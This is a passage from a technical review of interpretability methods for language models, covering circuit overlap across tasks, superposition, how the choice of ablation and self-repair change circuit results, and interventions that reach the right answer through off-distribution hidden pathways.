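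Two tasks can also share components because their answers have the same format, rather than because the model solves them with the same algorithm. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), attention heads selected on a symbolic task also affected the model's answers to a version of the task in ordinary language. Both versions require a yes or no, so, as the paper notes, the heads might weigh evidence in both or only help to produce the answer.

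The same concern applies to Li and Subramani's three multiple-choice tasks. Under RelP, the component circuits for CopyColors MCQA and the two ARC tasks have Jaccard indices between 0.46 and 0.86, although reading an object's colour from a passage has little in common with answering school science questions. The model may use the same components in each task to turn a chosen option into a letter.

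### Seventeen components that six tasks share

In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts per task and recorded where each of these heads attended when the model was about to answer.

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text marker | Attention to the body of the prompt |
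|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% |

L4H10 is an attention sink, a head that sends most of its attention to the first token whatever the text. Researchers often treat such heads as idle, but an idle head should not have a high attribution score, and L4H10 has one on six tasks. Either the rest of its attention matters or its attribution scores are too high. Ablating L4H10 alone would help determine which.

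L15H18 attends to the body of the prompt more than 99.9% of the model's heads do, and often to the words that determine the answer. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in Addition, 47% to the true and false values in Boolean Logic, and 47% to the names in IOI. The head seems more likely to perform a step these tasks share, fetching the relevant words, than to provide general support that any task would need. L9H21 attends unusually strongly to the answer letters in the multiple-choice tasks, which is consistent with these tasks sharing a way of answering.

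The three heads may therefore recur for different reasons. Attention patterns cannot confirm this, because they show where a head reads from but not what it passes on.

The researchers did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks. They suggest that MLP blocks store knowledge, convert tokens into a more useful form and adjust information about position, all of which could help with any task. We can rule out that the 14 blocks only supply a constant signal, because attribution methods miss components that do the same thing on the clean and corrupted prompts. But converting tokens depends on the input and still isn't specific to one task.

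### Superposition

Two tasks can depend on the same MLP block without sharing any computation within it. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could use entirely different neurons in the same block, and ablating the whole block would still damage both.

Superposition makes it harder to separate the two jobs. The term means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all have a neuron to themselves. Suppose that two neurons represent three features, each as a direction:

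$$u_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later part of the network reads how active feature 1 is by taking the dot product of the activations with $u_1$. If only feature 2 is active, the result is $u_2 \cdot u_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ instead of 0. The network can tolerate this interference if the features are rarely active together, or if it ignores negative values. All three features use the first neuron, so ablating it erases feature 1 and distorts the other two. Three tasks that each rely on a different feature would then appear to share a mechanism.

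If coarse units cause the overlap, circuits made of smaller units should overlap less. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits do overlap less, and their Jaccard index is at most 0.19 for every pair of tasks except the two ARC tasks (0.35–0.56). The multiple-choice format cannot fully explain the higher overlap between the ARC circuits, because CopyColors MCQA is also multiple-choice and its neuron circuit overlaps little with either of them.

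However, the overlap is low partly because the circuits are small. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, and two random sets of that size would share only about 21. The ablation results are therefore stronger evidence of specificity than low overlap is. But they cover only six tasks, and a neuron that looks dedicated to one of them might also be used in many others, like the transistors that seemed specific to one video game.

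### Circuits in the neuron basis

In a case study, Arora and colleagues used a neuron circuit to explain how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They chose 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

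One "say a capital" neuron also had a consistent role across 50 such questions. Changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of them. But the researchers chose this neuron for its high attribution score and did not measure its effect on other tasks. Some other neurons are clearly not dedicated to one concept. One in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

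### Units between neurons and components

Groups of neurons might be both consistent and specific. A group could keep the same role while its active members change from example to example, and it would not have to include everything else in an MLP block. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping, which they had previously done by hand. For each neuron they record two profiles on each prompt: how much each input token contributes to its activation, and how much the neuron raises or lowers each likely next token. The similarity of neurons $i$ and $j$ is

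$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons, $a_c$ is the similarity of their input profiles on prompt $c$, and $b_c$ is the similarity of their output profiles. Negative similarities count as zero. The fraction is high only if both $a_c$ and $b_c$ are high, so two neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions do not count as similar. A clustering algorithm then sorts the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers choose.

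The method recovered interpretable groups for the state capitals task. It also found groups in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responsible for harmful medical advice after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). The researchers could use these groups to steer the model.

The formula is weak for this purpose because it gives two neurons zero similarity if they never appear in the same circuit, however alike their roles are. Suppose one neuron represents "Mary" and another "Susan", and no prompt contains both names. They could be interchangeable parts of one procedure, but the method would group them only if other neurons linked them indirectly. The paper evaluates its groupings by how similar the members are, how even the group sizes are, and how often members have opposite effects. None of these measures shows whether ablating a group would leave performance on other tasks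 intact.

Another option is to redefine a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies across inputs, as Li and Subramani suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues' results support a similar idea, suggesting that search algorithms pick one of a class of subgraphs that do the same job. In their copying task, a core of edges that recurred for most word frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

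A family of subgraphs could cover the IOI features in Gemma 2 2B that changed with the names in the sentence. The family would need a rule, set in advance, for which subgraphs belong to it, such as "the features for whichever name occurs once". Without such a rule, researchers could choose a new set of units for each example, call the sets a family and never find an inconsistency.

A family does not automatically solve the problem of specificity. In the toy network, the family "C together with A, B or both" covers the minimal circuits for task 1, {A, C} and {B, C}, as well as the complete one. But every member contains C, so the family is specific only if researchers treat C as part of the background, as in Chang and Bergen's proposal.

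## How the choice of ablation changes the result

Every ablation replaces the signal it removes with something else, and so treats part of the model as background. If the replacement still carries some of the information the task needs, a circuit can pass the test without supplying that information itself. A finding that a circuit is necessary or sufficient therefore holds only for the replacement used.

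### What each replacement removes

On IOI, GPT-2 small has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Zero ablation removes both kinds of information from the ablated part, whereas Wang and colleagues' mean ablation removes only the second. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it should explain only how the model selects the right name.

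Their clearest example is a small transformer whose algorithm is known because it was built with Tracr. At each position, it outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge carries each token's position to an attention head. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this edge's activation with one from another prompt (resample ablation) changes nothing, whereas setting it to zero (zero ablation) destroys information that the algorithm requires. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation.

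This difference had already made the results of one evaluation misleading. Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms on this model and one other, using the circuits needed under zero ablation as the right answers. But the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, and they seemed to miss part of each circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuits needed under resample ablation, and had all three algorithms score edges, each recovered the correct circuits perfectly.

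### One circuit, many scores

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify. Researchers also choose how finely to divide the model into components, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, and whether to ablate them at every token position or only some. They can remove the signal from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and they can intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compare made the same six choices.

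Whether the IOI circuit scores well or fails depends on these choices. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% came from mean ablation of heads at specific tokens. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from individual sentences instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every token. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it favoured the wrong name. Ablating edges at specific tokens, the combination that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

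Smaller details also affected the score, which rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the averages and was higher when the recipient's name came second than when it came first. The 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and how it was tested. If Wang and colleagues had seen a score below 0%, they would probably have added or removed parts, and might have reached a different explanation of how the model solves the task.

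### Ablation as a dose

Even a single kind of ablation can do different things on different prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner. If a researcher replaces $a$ with some value $v$, the dose is

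$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value. At 0, the neuron no longer indicates which of the two statements the model was given. At −1, it has its normal value for the opposite statement.

The table works out the doses for two invented pairs of activations.

| Replacement | Activations 3 and 1 | Activations 2.1 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
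| None (normal value) | 1 | 1 |
| A dataset mean of 2.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Zero | −2 | −20 |

Mean ablation removes most of the neuron's evidence on the first pair, as an ablation should, but the same mean doubles the evidence on the second. Zero ablation reverses the evidence on both pairs and makes it much stronger than it ever is in normal use. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation was neutral on average in their models but not on each pair, because the dose depends on the data and is large for pairs with similar activations.

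### Self-repair

Self-repair can also hide the effect of an ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found, as Wang and colleagues had, that ablating the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small reduces the logit difference only slightly, by 0.28 from 2.57. Ablating these three heads together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Testing heads one at a time therefore understates the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate for ablated name movers but do little while the name movers are working.

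McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that this also happens outside IOI and in a larger model. They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla on 1,209 factual-knowledge prompts. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the later layers' contributions again.

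Another attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the top answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This happened even though DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads result from dropout.

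Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost contribution that does not show up in the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was found in many later layers of several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

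Some self-repair occurs because a transformer rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges every other contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. Zero ablation disturbs the rescaling most. For one head in Pythia 160M, setting a helpful output to zero could raise the logit of the right answer.

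Recent studies disagree about the rest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair involves no backup switching on. In each of their models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the evidence for the verdict. They then varied the dose to these neurons and measured how much 81 later units supported the right answer. For a unit $r$, the support was close to a straight line:

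$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, which opposes the main neurons in proportion to their signal. Weakening the signal weakens this opposition, which looks like compensation. In Gemma 2 9B, one neuron went from lowering the score of the right verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Of the 81 units, 52 were counterweights and 16 worked in the same direction as the main neurons. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

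There is independent evidence that models contain such opposition without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. The correction grows with the previous layer's output, so ablating a layer should also remove some of the next layer's correction. But GPT-2 does not show this pattern between adjacent layers, although it does show self-repair.

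Counterweights probably do not explain all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task, at one token, and chose units whose outputs concern words such as "true" and "false". *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL that retrieve the answer from earlier text, and self-repair restored 0.97 logits. Of these, 0.51 came from heads and MLP blocks outside the known group of suppressing heads. That portion could include genuine backups, unidentified counterweights, or both.

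Testing units one at a time in the intact model can miss those that compensate when others are ablated. Gong and colleagues propose measuring each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them ablated, then looking for heads whose effect is larger in the second case.

On IOI, this ranking separated the eight backup heads from the others with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking from the intact model. Adding the heads found with this method to a circuit without backups cut the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the method requires researchers to already know the main heads.

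### Interactions in patching estimates

Self-repair is one kind of interaction, where the effect of a part depends on what other parts are doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that interactions enter the results of noising (corrupting a unit in a clean run) but not of denoising (restoring it in a corrupted run). The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

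$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}) - (Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $Y$ is the score in each run. Suppose that corrupting the prompt changes every unit in the toy network from 1 to 0.

| Output | Unit patched | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(A, B)$ | A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $C \cdot \max(A, B)$ | C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

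The sign distinguishes the two cases that Heimersheim and Nanda described. It is negative for A, which another component can replace, and positive for C, which works only together with another component.

Both cases occur in GPT-2 small. One name mover head has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads on IOI, at 2.575, but ranks only twelfth by noising effect, at 0.294. The nine heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it all rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one of them does by denoising effect. Components are usually ranked by noising, so many published rankings are likely to understate the importance of components that have a substitute.

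Interactions shrink when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted IOI prompts by swapping the names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a correlation of 0.919). When they used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it fell to 0.15. But similar prompts can hide heads that respond to what the prompts share. Both prompts in a swapped pair contain a repeated name, and noising with these pairs would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26.

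Individual scores also don't predict the effect of ablating a group. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 lost by ablating only the 26 in the circuit. Shi and colleagues had found a similar pattern with edges. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit was ablated, so whether they help or harm depends on what else is ablated.

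Even the label "backup" may depend on the method. Wang and colleagues identified the eight backup heads with mean ablation and counted only their direct effect on the output. Four of these heads behave much like name movers, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, three of the four had about the same effect as before.

Tests on compiled models can hide these problems. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interactions were practically zero, because each operation reads only the variables it needs. A discovery method that does well on such programs may still do badly on a trained model.

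### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Ablating everything outside a circuit also affects the parts inside it, which then compute on inputs they would not receive in the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this context distortion. They tested whether it can make the worse of two circuits score higher on faithfulness.

They compared circuits of equal size, since a larger circuit might do better simply by including more of the model. For each circuit $S$, the faithfulness score $F(S)$ measured how closely its output probabilities matched the model's on one set of prompts. A second measure, $Q(S)$, was the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the model. On Greater-Than, $Q$ instead counted any year later than the starting year as correct. Faithfulness misranks a better circuit $B$ and a worse circuit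 $W$ if

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

The researchers took circuits from earlier studies and swapped some of their parts for the same number of parts from outside, which produced many circuits without a search algorithm. On four tasks in trained language models, faithfulness under resample ablation misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits. On Greater-Than, switching the faithfulness test to zero ablation raised the rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the higher-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 points worse on new prompts.

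Zero ablation was sometimes more reliable than mean ablation. When the researchers compared the published IOI circuit with altered versions of it, the misranking rate was 3.9% under zero ablation and 33.9% under mean ablation.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method produced. EAP is edge attribution patching with a plain gradient, and Edge-SP trains a mask that determines which edges to keep. The table gives results for the four tasks in trained models, all with resample ablation.

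| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss from choosing the higher score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 |

Misrankings are frequent, but the losses are small. Geng and colleagues measured $Q$ on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Some of the misrankings may be due to chance differences between circuits that are about equally good.

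A test of whether context distortion was the cause used 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a gap of at least half a point. The circuits were then rerun with some of the ablated edges restored to their values in the intact model on the same prompt. The circuits themselves stayed the same. In 96 of the 100 pairs, restoring some of these values gave the better circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring the ablated inputs of about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

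This is good evidence that the ranking depends on signals outside the circuit, but weaker evidence that normal signals give the right ranking. The search tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, and a search that flexible might also overturn correct rankings. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals can also supply information a circuit could not compute by itself.

$Q$ also depends on a choice of ablation. A circuit can be run only once something replaces the rest of the model, and $Q$ always uses resample ablation for this. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation and resample ablation rank circuits differently, but not that resample ablation is right. The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% avoid this problem because both measures used the same kind of ablation.

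### What a control rules out

Comparing a circuit with a random set of the same number of units, as Li and Subramani do, rules out the number of units as the reason for the circuit's effect. The effect might still arise because the circuit's units have larger outputs than the random ones, or because they write to a place where small changes disrupt the model.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control that matches the size of the disturbance instead of the number of units. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention with Mamba layers, another way of passing information along a sequence. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$, which changes the residual stream by $\bar{x} - x$. For the control, they shuffled the entries of this change and added the result at the same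 point. The shuffled change is exactly as large as the real one but is unrelated to what the block computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, a control that shuffled the change made by the ablation reduced accuracy about as much as the ablation itself. Across 50,000 images, the average difference between the two was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. An ordinary ablation study would have attributed the drop in accuracy to the loss of each block's computation. The ablation and the control differed more in two classifiers that use only attention, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T.

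The contrast arises partly because single blocks matter so little in MambaVision. Ablating one block lowered the smallest model's score by 0.34 points on average, compared with about 2 points in the other two classifiers. Ablating all blocks of one type caused a loss 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual losses, far more than the shuffled control did. The blocks' computations therefore matter, but ablating one block at a time hardly reveals this.

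Gong and colleagues used a strict control in a language model. They selected 16 of 5,000 random sets of three heads that most closely matched the name movers in the damage caused by ablating them, the size of the resulting change in the output, and their depth in the model. Ablating these sets instead of the name movers identified the backup heads with an average score of only 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backup heads therefore respond specifically to ablation of the name movers, not to any ablation of similar severity.

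### Conclusions that survive a change of ablation

Rushing and Nanda partly defend circuit research on the grounds that it only has to separate important parts from unimportant ones. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they will still stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect. The defence fails for borderline parts and for parts whose loss the model repairs completely.

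Geng and colleagues' results support this view up to a point. Faithfulness under resample ablation misranked 2,879 of about 50,500 pairs of altered circuits in trained models, but the loss was five points or more in only 333 of these. That is less than 1% of all pairs, so a researcher who relies on resample ablation will rarely choose a much worse circuit. With zero ablation, the number was 10,607, or about 21%.

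The most direct way to check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of ablation is to repeat the test with a different replacement. Li and Subramani found the same contrast between components and neurons under both zero and mean ablation, whereas the 87% score for the IOI circuit changes with almost every detail of the method. Changing the formula for the score is a poor substitute, because each formula uses outputs from the same ablated runs. Geng and colleagues tried three formulas on the altered circuits in trained models, and in 5,809 comparisons the worse circuit scored higher under all three.

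Researchers ranking components can run both noising and denoising. If the effects agree, interactions are small and the ranking depends little on the state of the rest of the model. If they disagree, the sign of the difference suggests whether a component has a substitute or depends on another component.

Researchers can also vary the dose instead of relying on one ablation. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to results at three doses, and the lines predicted the results at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. A conclusion about a line's slope does not depend on the dose that a particular ablation applies. However, the lines hold only between −1 and 1, and zero ablation often falls outside that range.

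Two ablations can disagree without either being wrong. In the Tracr model, zero and resample ablation give different circuits because one counts information about position as part of the task and the other does not. No further experiment can settle which is correct, so the researcher has to state which task the circuit is meant to explain. Someone who plans to switch off a behaviour has an easier choice, because they can test the exact ablation they intend to use.

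## Interventions that give the right answer by an unnatural route

When researchers patch an activation and the model gives the answer they predicted, they usually infer that the activation carries information the model relies on. But an intervention can put the model into an off-distribution state, one that no ordinary input produces. Parts of the model that never affect the output on ordinary inputs can become active in such a state and may produce the predicted answer.

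The risk is greatest when researchers patch a direction within a component's activations instead of the whole component. They do this because superposition can spread one piece of information over many neurons. Patching a direction, written as a vector $v$ of length 1, changes the activations $h$ only along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\, v$$

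### A unit that is always silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units and always outputs its input $x$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad\qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The first unit is disconnected, which means it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, which means it could change the output but is 0 on every input. Only the third unit transmits information from the input to the output.

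Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in activations from a run on the input 5.

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ as whole units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two runs differ along the patched direction only because $h_1$ differs. But the patch divides the change equally between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which raises $h_2$ from 0 to 2, a value no input produces. The output is exactly what the researcher would expect if the direction represented $x$.

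MLP blocks have many disconnected directions, along which changing the neuron activations does not change the block's output. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activation space are disconnected.

### The dispute over patched subspaces

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the desired answers when patched. The direction was supposed to represent whether the recipient's name comes first or second. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the S-inhibition heads send this information to the name movers through the residual stream. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them but contributes little.

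The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What was patched | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, the part that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole block did not help. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. In that case, the disconnected part is the part that the name movers do not read. Makelov and colleagues also found a stronger direction in the MLP block after replacing its weights with random numbers, so the effect did not depend on anything the block had learned.

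They expect the problem wherever an MLP block lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block's output weights can produce almost any vector, so some direction in the block could imitate the message that the later component reads. The block also receives that message as part of its input, so some of its disconnected activity will vary with the message. A search can combine this disconnected activity with the direction that imitates the message.

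Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion". They regard the directions as facts about how networks represent information. The toy network can be described in rotated coordinates, where the combined direction plays the role of $h_3$. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but argue that rotating the coordinates of a real model would mix activations from attention heads and MLP blocks, which do different jobs.

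Wu and colleagues also object to testing a direction by removing its disconnected part. In the toy network, even $h_3$ has such a part, because $h_2$ and $h_3$ can change together without changing the output. They calculate that patching $h_3$ without this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ would fail the test even though it is the genuine direction. But they did not rescale the shortened direction to length 1, which they say Makelov and colleagues' code does. With rescaling, the patch gives 5. The combined direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects its single output. The toy network is therefore too small for the test to separate good directions from bad ones, and this is only weak evidence against using the test on a block with 768 outputs.

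Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. Patching the direction in the MLP block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Their own earlier work, on a different model and task, had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters, because several components often share one signal and three such effects together would change the answer.

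Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only force the one answer it was trained to give. The IOI experiment avoided this problem by testing on new names and sentence templates. When Wu and colleagues repeated it, they too found the position information in the residual stream and hardly any in the MLP block. Neither paper establishes how often a hidden pathway would mislead a researcher who insists on a high success rate.

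### Harmless and pernicious divergence

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often move activations outside their natural distribution. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only a box with its sides parallel to the axes contains every point that can be made by mixing coordinates in this way.

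They also measured three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than the natural baseline.

Divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs. They illustrate this with a small network that reads four activations $(a, b, c, d)$ and chooses class A if any of three units is positive:

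$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5) \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\ b - 0.5) \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ a + b - c - d)$$

Each class has two natural inputs. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the class B activations should turn them into class A activations.

| Input | Activations | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
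| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both interventions succeed. The first works only through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input, while the second works through $u_1$, which also identifies the first natural example of class A. A success rate of 100% would not show this difference. Nobody trained the direction to exploit $u_3$.

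The same intervention can also cause a dormant change, which has no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal. At a strength of 0.8, the signal does not affect the network's ordinary choices, but it makes the network classify the altered first example as C instead of A. Researchers cannot test every context, so they can never fully rule out such changes.

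An off-distribution state is a problem for the claim that the model normally uses a direction, but may be acceptable if the claim is only that the direction can control the output. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers test their interventions in several contexts and report how far they move activations from the natural distribution. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows this advice. It reports both the displacement and its effects on behaviour, because behaviour can stay the same even when an intervention has caused a dormant change.

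Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to DAS. The penalty compares each patched activation with the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and they had no general method for distinguishing them.

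### Planting pathways to test the detectors

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions worked by the wrong route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four models (GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B). It used two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

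Each planted unit reads the input $z$ to a later MLP block along a direction $u$ and computes

$$a = \max(0,\ u \cdot z - b)$$

where the threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot z$ on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them and leaves the model's answers unchanged. It fires only if an intervention pushes the activity past its natural maximum. Liu and Chen gave these units four ways to influence the answer:

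- **Silent:** new units write directly to the output.
- **Hijack:** the signal drives one existing neuron.
- **Distributed:** the signal drives 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the signal drives 128 existing neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

Researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including patches of the full residual stream at one token, average differences and several forms of distributed alignment search (DAS). They also switched off the planted pathways to see which interventions depended on them. If an intervention had given the intended answer but no longer did so with the pathways off, it had succeeded by the wrong route.

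They then compared ways of detecting these cases without access to the switch. Each score in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong-route success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each range covers the averages for the different models, tasks and pathway types.

| Detector | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
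| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how activations normally vary | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Liu and Chen's test | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same test with a projection step | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

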